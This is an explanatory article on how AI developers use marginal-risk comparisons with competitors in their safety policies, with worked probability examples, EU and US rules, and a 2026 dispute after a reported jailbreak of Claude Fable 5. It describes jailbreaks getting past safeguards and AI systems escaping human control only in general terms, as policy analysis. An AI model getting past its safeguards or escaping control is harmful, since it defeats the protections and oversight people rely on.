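Anthropic has changed its position on competitors more than once. In 2023, it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, it replaced this with the much broader clause in the table. To use that clause, it would also have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

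Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a standard of absolute risk. The exception for competitors was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get this impression, although the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

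In February 2026, Anthropic removed language implying that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

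Before the separation, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI. It now starts from a lower level and will adopt stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

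The July policy uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. One threshold covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so later releases by competitors would not raise this threshold. For each type of threat, Anthropic also promises to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards.

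Anthropic considers competitors' models at a later stage. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved not only by the chief executive but also by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.

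These rules make the argument about competitors much more visible than it was in a footnote, and Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own share is small. But the additional approval applies only if Anthropic itself decides that the industry-wide risk is high and that the comparison played a major role. A high absolute risk also no longer implies a pause. Williams and Freund expect that a report admitting an unacceptable risk while defending a release would cause much less public reaction than a pause.

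They still prefer the rewrite to the old promise with its exception, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They worry most that other developers will weaken their commitments without becoming more open in return. They also think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation, since Anthropic itself says no company can solve the problem alone.

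One of Anthropic's remaining commitments applies when it is ahead of its competitors. The conditions are that it has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and that it has clear evidence no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development if necessary. This fits marginal reasoning, because a developer with no close competitor cannot argue that someone else would create the same risk anyway.

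### Checking the comparison

The developers' argument is reasonable for misuse, because blocking a malicious user achieves little if that user can get the same help from a less protected model. OpenAI wrote that another developer's unsafe release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Anthropic argued in its 2025 policy that its own addition to the risk would be small. Williams and colleagues suggest an unstated motive as well, since safeguards take money and time that a less careful competitor does not spend. They add that strong safeguards can help a company compete, for example by attracting customers and staff.

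To use the argument honestly, a developer would have to check three things. One is whether the competitor's model has crossed the threshold, which is hard to establish even for a developer's own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a developer may have only published test results, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or come from different tests than the developer's own. If the developer overestimates the competitor's model and weakens its own safeguards, it could create a new danger.

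The developer also has to check that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Companies keep some of their protections secret, and outsiders can't detect all of them from a model's behavior. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Williams and colleagues doubt that developers can compare safeguards reliably when they seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate their own. A company that wants to save money also has a reason to underestimate its competitors' safeguards.

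Finally, the developer has to check that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that must hold: attackers know about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

The first two conditions determine how many attackers already have the dangerous help. In a hypothetical example, 100 people want to carry out an attack. Each has a 1% chance of success without AI help and a 5% chance with an unprotected model. If all 100 can use the competitor's model, the expected number of successes is already five, and a second unprotected model adds none. But if only 40 know about it and are able to use it, the expected number is

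40 × 0.05 + 60 × 0.01 = 2.6

If a developer then removes the safeguards from a famous model that all 100 already use, the number rises to five. The developer expected this to add no harm, but it nearly doubles the harm. Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable.

They think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model gives an attacker a 0.9 chance of completing the first step and a 0.2 chance of completing the second, while another gives 0.2 and 0.9. An attacker who uses only one of the models has a 0.18 chance of success, but one who uses each model for the step it is better at has a 0.81 chance. A developer that compared only the overall scores would wrongly conclude that the two models were interchangeable and that its own added no risk.

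The argument is therefore most convincing when the less protected model is well known, easy to use and at least as good at every step.

### Accidents and loss of control

In an accident, a model causes harm that its user did not want, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. The argument about competitors depends on attackers looking for the least protected model, but accident victims are harmed by whichever model they happen to use.

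Suppose a developer and its competitor each have a chatbot with 10 million users. A chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of its users each year if its safeguards are weak, and one in a million if they are strong. If only the competitor's safeguards are weak, its chatbot harms 100 people a year and the developer's harms 10. If the developer weakens its safeguards to match, the total rises from 110 to 200. The additional 90 victims are the developer's own users, whom the competitor's chatbot would not have harmed.

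Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, doesn't fit the argument either. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model with the same chance could almost double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model escapes control is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

The second model's marginal risk is then 0.99 percentage points, nearly all of its absolute risk. The marginal risk could be lower if both models would fail for the same reason, since the second might then fail only when the first does. It could also be higher, because escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

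This difference may help explain an ambiguity in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code has separate commitments for safety and security. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, on security, appears to let a developer judge its risk relative to open-weight models. That makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. They find it less clear whether Commitment 5, on safety, allows the same comparison. Safety measures also have to prevent accidents, so allowing it for safety measures in general would be much harder to justify.

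NIST's draft guidance in the US also covers only added risk, but it applies to misuse, where the comparison is more defensible.

### Two models that each add nothing

Even if developers make every check correctly, their assessments of marginal risk can fail to attribute a danger to any of them. Suppose either of two models would raise the yearly probability of an attack from 1% to 5%. An attacker needs only one of them, so once one is available, releasing the other adds no marginal risk.

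| Models available | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| Only model A | 5% |
| Only model B | 5% |
| Both | 5% |

Once both models are available, each developer can correctly report that its own model adds nothing, A's by comparing the last row with the third and B's by comparing the last row with the second. The two reported contributions sum to zero, although the models together have added four percentage points.

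Each developer is right that withdrawing its model alone would not reduce the risk. But withdrawing both would reduce it by four points, so an authority that could restrict both would decide differently from either developer. The problem gets worse as the market grows. With ten such models, each developer could say that its own made no difference, and the risk would stay the same even if nine of them withdrew theirs.

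One way to divide the responsibility is to average each model's added risk over the possible orders of release. Whichever model comes first adds four points and the other adds none, so each averages two, and the shares add up to the correct total. But they don't predict how much one developer could reduce the risk by withdrawing its model, so they are more useful for deciding who should pay for harm or shared defences than for deciding whether to release a model.

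Courts have faced a similar problem with asbestos. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company could argue that he would have become ill even without its negligence, because of his exposure at the other four mines. Under the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, none of the five would be liable. Some courts therefore abandon the test in such cases and hold each company responsible.

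The analogy suggests that a developer could be liable for harm even if its marginal risk was zero. Its position might be worse if it had weakened strong safeguards, because it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The analogy is imperfect, however, because an AI developer's product usually causes this kind of harm through another person's deliberate crime. Courts also decide who should pay for past harm, whereas a developer deciding on a release wants to know what harm it can still prevent. Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis.

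Comparisons with competitors can also lower standards across the industry, either through the risk creep described earlier or because other developers copy the most careless one. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about a model Anthropic had released, and Anthropic relied heavily on a comparison with competitors. On 9 June, it had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence.

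Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it switched off both for everyone. The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order.

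Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a jailbreak of the model had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company said that no model could resist every jailbreak and that Fable 5's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use. It warned that applying the directive's standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

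Anthropic later supported the comparison with tests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same. This comparison is much easier than those in the safety frameworks, because Anthropic only had to check whether other models could produce specific results. If the tests are right, Amazon's results added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

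But those results show only part of the marginal risk. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Almost all of Fable 5's safety advantage over Mythos 5 therefore depended on those safeguards working, and even a harmless jailbreak can be evidence that someone will find a harmful one.

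Suppose the discovery of a minor jailbreak raised the estimated chance of a serious one from 1% to 2%, and a serious one would cause $10 billion in damage. The expected harm would rise by $100 million, even if the minor jailbreak caused no harm. Anthropic had some evidence that the chance of a serious jailbreak was low, since government, outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding one that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. By Anthropic's account, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so it is unclear whether officials rejected the comparison with other models or were worried about what people might find next.

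On 26 June, the government allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in addressing the risks (Fortune, 2026). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also says that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

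The new classifier may have done little to stop users from finding the flaws described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. If Anthropic is right, a user might still get a similar answer from the weaker model. The classifier would then reduce risk mainly by making it harder to use abilities that only Fable 5 has.

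After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. This baseline changes over time, and Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw then would have scored highly, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

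A moving baseline makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, since fixing one that reveals only public information prevents little harm. But it also brings back the problem of the two models. If the leading models all had a jailbreak that gave attackers the same help, each developer could give the jailbreak in its own model a low score because attackers could use another model instead. The developers could avoid this by treating the shared weakness as one problem and fixing it together, which should be easier when they have agreed on a common scale.

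The dispute did not settle which baseline the government will use. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. They also quote Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, who asked how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If such models become available in the US, restricting an American model with the same abilities would prevent less misuse, so American developers would have a stronger argument from marginal risk.

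Meanwhile, the government had begun to intervene before release. At its request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that OpenAI did not want this to become the long-term default. Both companies asked for a more predictable process. A published rule would need to specify a baseline, or developers and officials could again disagree about the same test results.

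### Objections to the concept itself

Some critics think developers should stop using marginal risk to justify dangerous work. They compare AI companies to laboratories that study dangerous viruses. They argue that if a laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, that risk isn't acceptable just because another laboratory's security is equally poor.

The laboratory comparison is a good objection to the excuse that everyone else is doing it, but a correct calculation of marginal risk also counts against the second laboratory. Leaks are accidents, so its poor security nearly doubles the total risk. If two similar dangers are substitutes, it is reasonable to assume that the second adds little risk, but not otherwise.

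Critics also argue that there are too few leading developers for the excuse to work. If there are three to ten, each would be responsible for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. If that total is a high probability of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

One reply is that the last developer's share can be much smaller than that. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI determines the outcome, and there is a 90% chance that it is unsafe.

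| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total instead of a third. The critics' simple division is more accurate when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the third would add 0.98 points to a total of 2.97, which is almost exactly a third.

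However, correcting the arithmetic strengthens the critics' conclusion. A rule that allowed any developer to add up to three percentage points of risk would let the third developer proceed in a world with an 89% chance of catastrophe. The rule would be least restrictive when the existing risk was highest, because each developer could then add only a little more.

Another reply is that developers justify their work by the belief that their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, not by its low marginal risk. They may believe, for example, that they are more careful than whoever would replace them. If they are right, their marginal risk is negative. Anthropic makes this kind of argument, but its July 2026 policy also allows decisions to be based partly on its small contribution to total risk. Critics can therefore object to the role of marginal risk in the policy without making any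 claim about its writers' motives.

The more serious disagreement is about whether developers could stop together. A calculation of marginal risk normally takes the other developers' behaviour as given, so it can't show what an agreement would achieve. At an 80% risk of extinction, any sensible developer would prefer that nobody built the system, and would hold back as long as it was confident enough that the others would too. At lower risks, a developer might be tempted to go ahead while the others waited, so an agreement would need enforcement.

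Some commitments in Anthropic's policy depend on what competitors do, which Anthropic hopes will help avoid a race to the bottom. To apply these commitments, Anthropic must know how advanced other developers are and how careful they are being, and it warns that it will often not have enough information to tell.
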